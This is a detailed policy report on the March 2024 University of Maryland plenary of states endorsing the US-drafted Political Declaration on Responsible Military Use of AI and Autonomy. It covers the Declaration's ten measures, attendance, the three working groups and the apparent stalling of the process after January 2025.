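# The First Plenary of States Endorsing the Political Declaration on Military AI, University of Maryland, March 2024

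## What had the states endorsed, and why did they meet?

On 19 and 20 March 2024, officials from sixty governments met at the University of Maryland, College Park, or online, to begin carrying out the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration). The Declaration is a non-binding set of ten practices drafted by the United States. The meeting was the first plenary of the endorsing states, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), an account by the university's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM), which co-hosted the plenary. No treaty on the subject existed, and the organisers wanted to move from collecting signatures to changing what armed forces do.

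### A promise without legal force

A political declaration records what governments intend to do. Unlike a treaty, it creates no duties under international law. A government that disregards it breaks its word, which may hurt its relations with allies, but does not act unlawfully by doing so.

Steene and Jenks (2023) write in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that endorsement neither changes a state's existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop the Declaration; Chris Jenks was a law professor and legal adviser to the US Army. Endorsing states remain bound by the treaties each has joined and by the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which apply to every state as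 customary law.

Endorsement carries political commitments. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists six of them after the measures, although CISSM counts seven. Endorsing states will implement the measures, declare their commitment publicly and release "appropriate information" about implementation, and support other efforts towards lawful and responsible use. They will also continue discussions with one another, refine the measures or add to them, and promote them to the rest of the world. The text provides for no inspections, reporting dates or body to judge whether a state has kept its commitments, and each government decides what information is appropriate to release.

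### The ten measures

In plain words, each endorsing state agrees that it should:

- A. Have its military organisations adopt these principles and put them into practice.
- B. Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help its forces to apply humanitarian law and protect civilians.
- C. Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons among them.
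- D. Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.
- E. Make sure that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using AI.
- F. Develop AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that its own defence personnel can understand and audit.
- G. Train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to know what a system can and cannot do, so that they judge each case in context and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking.
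- H. Give each AI capability explicit, well-defined uses, and engineer it for those uses.
- I. Test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously over a system's whole life and, where a system goes on learning, make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded.
- J. Put safeguards in place against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

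The word "appropriate" gives each government considerable discretion. Steene and Jenks defend its use for testing and safeguards on the grounds that precautions should be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. They explain that Measure D covers only "unintended" bias because a military may want some biases, for example in a screening tool built to favour air-defence officers for promotion. They also explain that Measure F gives no one outside a state's defence establishment a right to look at anything, and that Measure C covers only development and deployment, while Measures B, E and G cover use.

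The measures apply to all military AI. Steene and Jenks list payroll, accounting and recruitment software alongside intelligence systems, tools that advise commanders, and weapons. Breaking Defense, in *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out 'responsible AI'* (2024), gave predictive maintenance as a mundane example and Project Maven, an American system that helps to designate targets, as one closer to combat. A senior State Department official told the outlet that legal review, training and auditable methods were bedrock principles "whether it's in the back office or on the battlefield". The text's definitions are correspondingly loose. Artificial intelligence means the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and autonomy is a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation.

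### From The Hague to the revised text

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. "We invite all states to join us," she said, as quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*. That article names Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, as the Declaration's author, while Steene and Jenks credit a larger group in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners.

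The first version of the declaration listed twelve practices, and the United States was its only public supporter. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, describes the country at that point as "largely speaking alone". No endorsing states had been announced by the autumn, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account from the American Society of International Law. The same account traces the practices to the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles and to similar ones that NATO had adopted, so the United States was asking other governments to endorse what was largely American policy.

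The revised text followed in November 2023, with ten practices instead of the twelve in the February list, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, describes the change as a consolidation, but the number fell because the drafters deleted the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to the closing commitments. The pledge to keep talking therefore remains, although Depp writes that the revision abandoned it. The drafters also removed a sentence asking states to consider how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI.

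Some of the new wording is stronger. It mentions automation bias and the use of AI to protect civilians for the first time, and development methods must now be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. Depp also welcomes the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias, which he takes to mean that states should deal with bias before it appears. But the change may only reflect a move from the Pentagon's term to NATO's, since the two passages quoted by Steene and Jenks show that the Pentagon uses "deliberate" and NATO uses "proactive".

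Depp does not discuss other edits that loosened the text. In the February version, "appropriate care" included "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the November version omits those words. Originally, states were to build systems that could detect unintended consequences and that people could shut down. The final measure J lists these abilities as examples of safeguards that a state might choose.

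### The missing nuclear clause

The largest change concerned nuclear weapons. Under the February text, states should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop led its report of the launch, *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, with this provision. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the same promise in a 2022 joint paper, as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

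Two explanations for the removal are on record. According to Su and her co-authors, Jenkins said at the launch event on 13 November 2023 that consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Depp says many signatories were reluctant to agree to rules for nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that objects to nuclear weapons as such would be unlikely to sign a rule about them after a few months of talks. But Depp names no objecting government, and Jenkins's explanation is the official one.

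American policy did not change. At a public event in January 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz said that the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review already required human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and he invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment. The clause reappeared almost word for word in the outcome document of the second REAIM summit in September 2024.

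### Who had signed by March 2024

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023. Kahn and Depp count 31 states in that group, while Steene and Jenks count 32 without saying whether they include the United States. The figure of 31 appears to include the United States, based on the title of a news story listed by the Center for a New American Security, *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*.

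The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) names 45 governments besides the United States. Later counts also come from Vergun's Pentagon news story, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and from officials speaking in early 2024.

| Date | Endorsing states | United States included? | Source |
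|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | Yes | U.S. State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Not stated | Vergun |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | Yes | Horowitz, in CSIS |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Apparently yes | Breaking Defense |

Kahn's article of 21 January gives 49 endorsing states, probably an older figure that Horowitz's had already superseded. The 53 most likely includes the United States, because the State Department official compared it with the earlier 46, which included the United States. CISSM's total of 54, after one more state joined during the plenary, is consistent with this.

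The November list was mostly European, but it also included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and four African states: Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine were among those that joined over the winter. China, Russia and India did not join.

### Why a meeting was wanted

The endorsing states had promised each other "continued discussions", and the United States had given a date for them. Steene and Jenks, writing on the day of the November launch, expected a first meeting in the first quarter of 2024 to share best practices and lessons learned. In January, Horowitz spoke less specifically of "a potential plenary session in the first half of 2024" and hoped more states would join before it. DefenseScoop reported in *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* that it had asked the Pentagon and the State Department why the timetable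 had apparently slipped and got no answer. The plenary opened on 19 March, within the original first-quarter target.

There was also a practical reason to meet. The declaration is so general that it gives a defence ministry little idea of what an adequate test looks like, for example, and the governments that had endorsed it differed enormously in what they knew. The State Department official told Breaking Defense that the aim was to keep states focused and to build "practical capacity". Countries with advanced programmes could refine their policies by comparing them, and poorer ones could "get ahead of the issue" before they spent money on military AI. The official thought even the invitations were useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for the subject and whom to send.

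Kahn points out that an existing forum, the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense, had only 16 participating countries. She thought the Declaration's supporters now had to keep up momentum and find a way to measure progress. The United States planned for an endorsing state to host a plenary each year, with smaller groups working in between and reporting back.

### How the process differs from REAIM and the UN talks

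The Declaration is separate from REAIM, although Jenkins launched it at a REAIM summit. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM series, which is open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The first summit drew about 2,000 people, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2023). It produced a Call to Action that 57 states, including China, agreed on. In Kahn's view, that text mainly urges states to recognise the importance of military AI and of safety standards, without substantial new measures. The Declaration is more specific, and its meetings are for governments only. The plenary was held behind closed doors. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state whose bureau dealt with arms control, described it to Breaking Defense, in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), as a place where governments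 could discuss their challenges and questions.

The UN talks have a narrower subject, and many of the participating states have a more ambitious goal. Since 2016 a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has dealt with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), broadly weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The group decides by consensus, and Russia and China take part. According to the American Society of International Law's account, a clear majority of states want a binding instrument, but the United States opposes one, and the group has not agreed on a definition of the weapons.

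Campaigners for a ban therefore suspected that the Declaration was a way to bypass the UN. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort towards a treaty. The State Department official denied this on the eve of the plenary, calling the UN discussions important and productive. The official said disagreement over LAWS would continue but should not hold up progress on other military uses of AI.

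## Who attended, and what happened over the two days?

The State Department organised the plenary with the Department of Defense, and CISSM co-hosted it in Thurgood Marshall Hall, part of the university's School of Public Policy. Delegates could attend in person or online. The sessions were closed, and neither a full programme nor a list of delegations appears to be public. The main public sources are the co-host's article, interviews and briefings that American officials gave afterwards, and a Ukrainian press release. The co-host and the officials of both countries had an interest in making the meeting look worthwhile, which is less of a concern for attendance figures than for remarks about how well a presentation went.

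### Counting the delegations

CISSM reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries attended, including those online. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), an entry in the law firm's tracker of AI regulation, gives the same figures. The entry appears to condense a State Department announcement, so it is not an independent count.

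Breaking Defense interviewed Stewart and her Pentagon counterpart at the plenary, Madeline Mortelmans, after the meeting. Its report gives only a rough count of representatives, "over 150", but breaks down the 60 countries into 46 endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 observers. Stewart repeated the figure of 14 on 4 April, in an interview published in Arms Control Today as *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024).

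| Source | People | Governments taking part | Endorsing states in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense, before the meeting | Over 100 expected | At least 42 endorsing states expected | 53 |
| CISSM | 161 | 60 | 54 |
| Akin Gump | 161 | 60 | 54 |
| Breaking Defense, after the meeting | Over 150 | 46 endorsing states and 14 observers | 54 |
| Arms Control Today | Not given | 14 observers; endorsing states not given | 54 |

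A State Department official gave the forecast in the first row the week before. The official counted only endorsing states, so the forecast of 42 is comparable to the final 46 endorsing states, not to all 60 countries. The headcount rose more, to 161, about 60 above the official's minimum. Observers explain some of that increase and online attendance may explain more, but no account breaks down the 161 by country or by how people took part.

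Eight endorsing states evidently did not attend, although they could have joined online. The countries that attended sent fewer than three people on average, and the hosts presumably brought more, so many delegations probably consisted of one or two officials. The State Department official had expected military officers alongside civilians from foreign ministries and science and technology agencies. No breakdown of who came is public.

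The accounts name ten of the 46 endorsing states. The United States, Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal took on leading working groups, and CISSM or American officials mention contributions by South Korea, Ukraine, the Netherlands, Japan and Singapore. The accounts don't name any of the 14 observers. A government might have sent an observer because it was thinking of endorsing, or only to learn what its neighbours were doing, so the observers' presence is weak evidence of wider support.

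Forty-six states attended the plenary. That was also the total number of endorsing states in November 2023, but the total had grown by March. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, Stewart's principal deputy, recalled meeting "54 endorsing states here in Washington last month". He gave the total number of endorsing states instead of the number that attended, and placed the College Park meeting in Washington. He also said "we and now 54 partners", which would make 55 with the United States, but his other answers refer to a group of 54. The transcript is dated May 2024, although "last month" would put the briefing in April.

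According to CISSM, one government endorsed the Declaration during the plenary, bringing the total from 53 to 54. Neither CISSM nor Stewart, Dean or Akin Gump names the government. The Akin Gump entry is dated the first day but describes both days in the past tense, so it does not show when the new endorsement came.

### The keynotes and the choice of a university

Stewart gave the opening keynote, and Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, plans and capabilities, gave the closing one on the second day. CISSM presents the pairing as a sign of how closely American diplomats and military officials had worked together on the Declaration. Neither speech's text appears to be public.

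CISSM quotes Stewart as saying it was fitting to begin the work at an institution "itself engaged in cutting-edge technical work on AI" instead of "a more traditional diplomatic setting". According to CISSM, the State Department also meant the choice of venue to symbolise partnership between governments and other sectors. The Declaration deals with what governments should do, but CISSM argues that they need industry, civil society and universities to supply ideas and catch blind spots.

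The campus was a natural place for a technical conversation, and researchers from the host university addressed the delegates. The accounts mention no company or campaign group among the participants.

### What governments told one another

CISSM reports that "numerous states" briefed the meeting on the policies and practices they were developing to carry out the measures, naming South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands. South Korea was due to host the second REAIM summit that September. Neither its briefing nor the Dutch one appears to be public.

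Dean praised "really outstanding interventions" by Singapore, South Korea and Japan but did not describe what they said. He probably picked those three because he was speaking to journalists from the Asia-Pacific region, soon after a trip to Singapore and Vietnam.

More is on record from Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing* and Rubryka's *Ukraine dominates battlefield technology development and testing on global stage* (2024) both relay a Ukrainian defence ministry statement about remarks by Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy minister. She told the meeting that Ukraine was among the world's leaders in developing and testing new technology in combat. She said it had ways of using AI in unmanned systems, some of them already in use at the front. She contrasted this with Russia, which she accused of using AI in its Shahed drones to destroy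 hospitals, schools and orphanages.

Neither outlet gives details of the Ukrainian systems or evidence for the claim about the Russian ones. The quoted remarks also don't cover how Ukraine tests its weapons, trains their operators or reviews their legality, all of which a briefing on the measures would have to include. The press service may have left these subjects out, since a ministry at war has more reason to publicize its drones than its audit procedures. The only policy the two articles mention is a national AI development plan, which the government approved in 2020, three years before the Declaration, and which runs to 2030.

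### The Toolkit presentation

In the best-documented session, Matthew Kuan Johnson, the Pentagon's acting chief of responsible AI and the chief architect of its Responsible AI Toolkit, took delegates through the Toolkit and answered their questions. The Toolkit is a guide that the Pentagon put online in November 2023 to help its own staff apply its AI ethics principles to real projects, though anyone can consult it.

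In the Toolkit, one military tried to spell out the testing and safeguards that the Declaration describes only in general terms. A few days later, at a panel covered by Breaking Defense, Johnson said governments still had to move from high-level principles to processes, benchmarks, tests and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles". That is a more demanding standard than the Declaration's commitment to release "appropriate information".

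Stewart, one of the hosts, called the presentation "amazing", and Johnson, who gave it, told the panel that he had received "incredibly positive feedback" from allied nations, which liked the American readiness to share materials openly. Breaking Defense quotes no foreign delegate on the Toolkit, and praise for the presentation does not show that any defence ministry has adopted the Toolkit.

The Pentagon had its own reasons for promoting the guide. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, a set of slides dated a month before the plenary, began with a quotation from Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks about winning the competition with China because of American values. They then argued that responsible AI gives soldiers and commanders better grounds for confidence in their systems, and so sustains "our tactical edge". There is no record of whether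 Johnson made the same case in College Park. It would have been awkward to make to an audience that included neutral Austria and 14 governments that had not endorsed the declaration.

### Bias, black boxes and the university's research

According to CISSM, unintended bias came up repeatedly over the two days. CISSM describes some bias in data as unavoidable and expresses concern about militaries relying on that data. A system might discriminate by gender, race or religion, or it might mistake noncombatants for legitimate targets, "with deadly consequences". Recruitment or promotion software could also discriminate, so the problem is not limited to weapons. Under Measure D, states should minimise unintended bias, which is consistent with the view that they cannot eliminate it. CISSM does not report what level of bias the delegates would have accepted or how they proposed to measure it.

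Bias also came up on the first day when Nancy Gallagher, CISSM's director, spoke with Ted Lieu, a congressman from California. Lieu said algorithms "are not designed to seek the truth" but to return "the most popular response". He co-chaired a new bipartisan task force on how Congress could promote American leadership in AI while guarding against deliberate or accidental misuse, and was the only legislator among the speakers CISSM mentions.

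This description is too simple for AI in general. It fits a chatbot, which developers first train to predict likely text, better than a system that classifies objects in drone footage. The concern applies to both, though, because either can produce a plausible answer that is wrong. According to CISSM's account, the most advanced models are also black boxes even to their developers, and poor or incomplete data can further corrupt the results. People will struggle to trust a system much if they cannot trace how it reached its output.

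This is a serious difficulty for Measure F, which calls for methods that a state's defence personnel can understand and audit. If a model's own makers cannot explain its outputs, a ministry that buys it is unlikely to do better. The ministry could still audit the data, documentation and test results, and the measure arguably requires no more than that. But such an audit would show how often a system fails in tests without showing why. CISSM records no answer from the plenary to this problem.

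Paul Lopata gave an overview of AI research across the campus. He was a visiting research scientist at the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which develops applications for government clients. One of his examples was a field experiment in which several intelligent agents exchanged information and worked together. Lopata had previously been the Pentagon's principal director for quantum science, and he drew on that job to discuss the difficulty of governing fast-moving technologies with both civilian and military uses.

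The leaders of the new working groups also presented their plans for the coming year and invited every interested endorsing state to take part.

### How Stewart and Mortelmans explained the meeting afterwards

More is on the public record from the two keynote speakers' interviews than from their speeches. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that the Declaration must be "not just a piece of paper". She said the point was what states actually do and how to build their ability to meet the standards they had accepted. She denied that the United States wanted to impose its own standards on countries with different institutions and levels of technology. Many of them had expertise that the Americans could use, she said, citing Ukraine's wartime experience with AI and autonomy. Stewart agreed that "we don't have a monopoly on good ideas", but called the Pentagon's decade or more of experience invaluable.

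Breaking Defense observed that the agenda nevertheless "drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach", from its ethics principles to the Toolkit. This need not contradict the two officials, since a government with no policy on military AI has to start from someone else's, and the Pentagon had published more than most. Still, the delegates were studying an American method for carrying out a largely American text. The national briefings are the main evidence that ideas also passed from other states to the United States, but too little of their content is public to show how much.

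Stewart and Dean repeatedly brought up Measure H, under which each AI system should have explicit, well-defined uses. Stewart told Breaking Defense that the idea sounds basic but is easy to get wrong. She mentioned lawyers who were fined for citing cases ChatGPT had invented, and her own children, who had tried and failed to make it do their homework. She said the risks in a military setting would be "catastrophic". Dean worried about governments buying an AI application and then using it for something its designers never intended.

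Stewart told Arms Control Today about a similar danger, in which a military designs a system for one use and then, during an operation, moves it to a different setting without adapting it. She said problems of this sort were what "we have been discussing". Her example makes the measure's purpose clearer than the Declaration's wording does. A system can pass every test for its original task and still be dangerous in a new one because nobody has tested it there.

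The interviewers also asked about Lavender, an AI system that, according to press reports, Israel was using to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. They asked whether this was the automation bias that the Declaration tells states to avoid. Stewart would not comment on the reports and said only that she hoped countries would take steps to prevent automation bias. Her caution was understandable in a diplomat, but it also shows that a general commitment settles little about a particular case when no one is responsible for applying it.

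She was more forthcoming about a treaty. Asked whether she saw a place for a legally binding agreement, she answered "Eventually, yes", provided that states could agree on the best way forward. This was softer than the American opposition to a binding instrument in the UN talks on LAWS, though she gave no date. She worried that AI changes so quickly that a treaty might soon be out of date, but pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members update the lists of chemicals it covers. A treaty on military AI could include a similar procedure. Her other objection, that governments have no agreed definition of AI, is harder to answer, because a treaty has to make clear which systems it binds, while a voluntary declaration can manage with a loose definition.

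## What work did the meeting set up, and what became of it?

The delegates at College Park set up three working groups and planned to meet again within about a year. The groups' leaders and tasks are known mainly because Stewart and Mortelmans described them to Breaking Defense. Very little is on record about what the groups did next, and the second plenary does not appear to have taken place.

### The yearly cycle

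The week before the first plenary, a senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States wanted the plenaries to continue every year indefinitely, hosted by endorsing states around the world. Between plenaries, smaller groups of like-minded states would hold exchanges, workshops and wargames (simulated conflicts in which officers play out their decisions). These groups would report to the next plenary, where all the endorsing states would write down the lessons, debate what to do next and set the agenda for another year.

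This suited a text as general as the Declaration. A few governments interested in testing might design a test procedure in a year and then offer it to the others, which all fifty-four couldn't do in a two-day meeting. Hosts outside the United States would also have made the process look less American. But each year's work depended on someone calling the next plenary. Neither Breaking Defense nor CISSM mentions a secretariat or a budget, so without a new host the groups would have had nobody to report to.

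### Who led which group

Breaking Defense described each group's subject after the meeting. Matching those descriptions to the text of the Declaration gives the following division:

| Working group | Leaders | Measures | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
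| Oversight | Austria | B, C, D | Legal review, senior officials, unintended bias |

The organisers seem simply to have divided the list into three blocks, starting from B. No group covered measure A, under which military organisations adopt the principles and put them into practice. Measure A may not have needed a group, since a state that carries out the other nine measures has largely done what A requires. But A is the easiest measure for an outsider to check, by looking for a published policy, and no group had the job of finding out which of the 54 governments had one.

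Mortelmans said the United States chose assurance, the engineering work of showing that a system does its job and fails safely, because technical measures were where "we had particular comparative advantage". Breaking Defense added that other countries would concentrate on people and institutions. Neither official is on record explaining why Bahrain, Canada, Portugal or Austria took the roles they did. Before the meeting, the State Department official had stressed that the endorsing states were not the "usual suspects" from NATO. Having Bahrain, a Gulf monarchy, and Austria, a neutral country, among the leaders helped to make that point.

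Austria led the group alone, "at least for now" in Breaking Defense's words, and no later account names a partner. It was also a leading advocate of action on LAWS at the UN. In April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons that drew more than 1,000 representatives from 144 countries, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

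Palayer and Bruun also describe a legal dispute between Austria and the United States in that year's UN talks. Austria argued that humanitarian law rules out autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace to a responsible person. The United States disagreed and warned against confusing the law with practices that help states comply with it. Austria, which was in charge of legal review, therefore read the law more strictly than the United States, which had drafted the Declaration. A working group could have avoided this dispute if it had compared review procedures, but not if it had written common criteria for passing a review.

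The governments had probably chosen the five nations that would lead the work before the meeting, since CISSM reports that the leaders presented their plans for the year there. Breaking Defense, however, wrote that the delegates "picked five nations" at the meeting.

### An illustration: a tool that flags targets in drone video

Suppose an army wants an AI tool to watch drone video and flag possible military vehicles for a human analyst.

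The assurance group would start by defining the tool's purpose precisely enough to test, such as "flag armoured vehicles on open ground, in daylight, from this camera" rather than "find targets". Suppose that in tests the tool flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 200 vehicles of each kind, it would raise 190 correct flags and 4 false ones. Near a town with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it would raise 19 correct flags and 40 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be on civilian vehicles.

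The tool and its error rates are the same in both places, so the group would ask for results from every setting where the army plans to use it. It would also ask about safeguards, such as a warning when the video looks unlike the test footage, or a quick way to switch the tool off and go back to watching by eye.

An analyst who learned to trust the flags at the front might keep trusting them in the town, where conditions differ, and that automation bias could cause harm. The accountability group would ask whether training covers this risk and whether analysts have enough time to check each flag. It would also want records of the footage developers used and of the version running each day, because investigators could not reconstruct what went wrong in a mistaken strike without them.

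Austria's group would ask who may approve the move from the front to the town, and whether lawyers must then review the tool again. The tool doesn't fire anything, so a state that reviews only weapons might never review it. Another question is whether some civilians bear more of the errors than others. If the training footage contained few local farm lorries, the tool might wrongly flag them far more often than cars. Bias was the oversight group's subject, but detecting this bias would require the assurance group's tests, so the two groups would have had to work together.

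### What the groups produced

Palayer and Bruun list the groups' tasks as holding technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards. Standards would have been the most substantial product, because a military can meet or fail to meet them. No standard, guidance or workshop report from any of the three groups appears to be public. The groups may still have been active, since the process was closed by design and the Declaration leaves each government to decide what to release.

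The best public sign of activity is an event on 29 October 2024, which Palayer and Bruun cite as a source for their list of tasks. It was a side event, a meeting that delegations hold alongside official UN business, with "Delivering Concrete Solutions" in its title. According to the description accompanying the 72-minute recording on UN Web TV, viewers would learn how endorsing states were "putting principles into action" through expert exchanges, shared practices and capacity-building, meaning help for states with less expertise. The description is promotional and gives no example of an exchange that had taken place, but it shows that the organisers were presenting the work as under way seven months after the plenary. Palayer and Bruun also cite the recording, at about twelve minutes, for the accountability group's focus on training and documentation, so speakers discussed at least that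 group's work.

On the same day, the Pentagon's AI office hosted an invitation-only forum on responsible AI in Reston, Virginia, which included participants from NATO and Indo-Pacific countries and a demonstration of the Toolkit. Some of the exchange that the Declaration called for therefore took place at an event that was not run by a working group. In a recorded speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Hicks said that "almost 60 nations" now endorsed the Declaration, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). The outlet compared archived copies of the official list and found Panama, Ethiopia and Israel among the newer names.

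Palayer and Bruun put the number of endorsing states at 58 at the end of December 2024, four more than at the end of the plenary nine months earlier. Seven governments had joined in the four months before the plenary, and another joined during it. The United States had probably already signed up most of the governments that were easy to persuade.

### The missing second plenary

In March 2024 the organisers expected the full group to meet again in 2025, but had not chosen a place. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. No date, host or report of a second plenary appears to be public.

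*The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security in February 2026, says the process held a plenary, established working groups and then "stopped" with the change of administration. *AI in the Military Domain*, published in the same journal after UN talks in June 2026, says the United States "suspended its efforts" despite considerable support among like-minded states. "Suspended" leaves more room for a return than "stopped", but neither article quotes an official decision, so the difference in wording may mean little.

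*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration. The past tense is some corroboration because Horowitz had been one of the Pentagon officials behind the Declaration, although he was no longer in government when the paper appeared.

The evidence on the other side is weak. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), the next year's edition of the yearbook chapter, points out that the UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI listed the Declaration among existing initiatives. But that report summarised submissions from governments and others, so it shows only that the Declaration was still a reference point, which it could be without anyone working on it. The United States appears to have made no public statement since January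 2025 reaffirming the Declaration or withdrawing from it.

Given the timing, the change of administration is the most likely cause, though perhaps not the only one. Neither Palayer and Bruun's review of 2024 nor the description of the October event names a host for the next plenary, so preparations may already have been running late. Austria, Bahrain, Canada or Portugal could have called a meeting without the United States, but none of them is known to have tried. The United States had written the text, recruited the supporters and organised the only plenary, and the other leaders may have had neither the staff nor the wish to take over that work.

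### The American position in 2025 and 2026

On 6 November 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, after voting for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the result as 166 to 5 with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. Just Security dates the vote to October, but Klare gives the exact day. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 to 5, according to Bruun and colleagues. The resolution required little, and its main practical step was three days of informal talks in Geneva.

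In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the delegation objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces. That objection does not apply to the Declaration, a voluntary text that Washington itself drafted outside the UN, and the delegation even welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". Yet its list of American achievements, which included the first military policy on autonomous weapons and the first military ethics principles for AI, left the Declaration out. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for 27 October, also omits the Declaration, though it claims that the United States sets the "gold standard" for responsible military AI and offers to work with other countries. An administration that wanted to keep the process alive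 would have had good reason to mention the Declaration both times.

The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". It limits AI to "any lawful use". This limit covers less than the Declaration, since most of the Declaration's ten measures address problems that a lawful system can still have, such as poor testing or badly trained operators.

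The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, Reuters, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its outcome document. The United States did not sign, though it had supported the previous summit's document. This is stronger evidence of a change in the US position than the UN vote, because the REAIM text, like the Political Declaration, was non-binding and came from outside the UN. Its contents were also similar, including robust testing, training for personnel and clear chains of command. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some other governments hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uneasy because this document was more concrete than earlier ones.

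American domestic policy has kept some of the Declaration's language. A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a presidential memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that fielded systems are robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These aims overlap with the subjects of the assurance and accountability groups, but the administration appears to have stopped pursuing them with other governments. It did not attend the Geneva talks that same month, and Just Security called it the most notable absentee.

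In September, in separate negotiations, American and Russian representatives removed several safeguards from a draft UN text on lethal autonomous weapons, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post investigation. In late November, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Shenzhen agreement includes China, which never joined the Declaration, but it has nothing like the Declaration's ten measures or working groups. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Declaration's own process has resumed.

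### Proposals to revive the work or move it

Three researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin (2025), called for the United States to revive the effort in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*. They wanted the State Department to build on the Declaration by sharing information on how to make sure that AI-enabled weapons perform as designed, which was essentially the assurance group's job. They appealed to American interests, arguing that an accident with anyone's military AI could harm civilians, escalate a crisis or turn the public against the technology, and that a country that shares its testing methods influences how others arm themselves.

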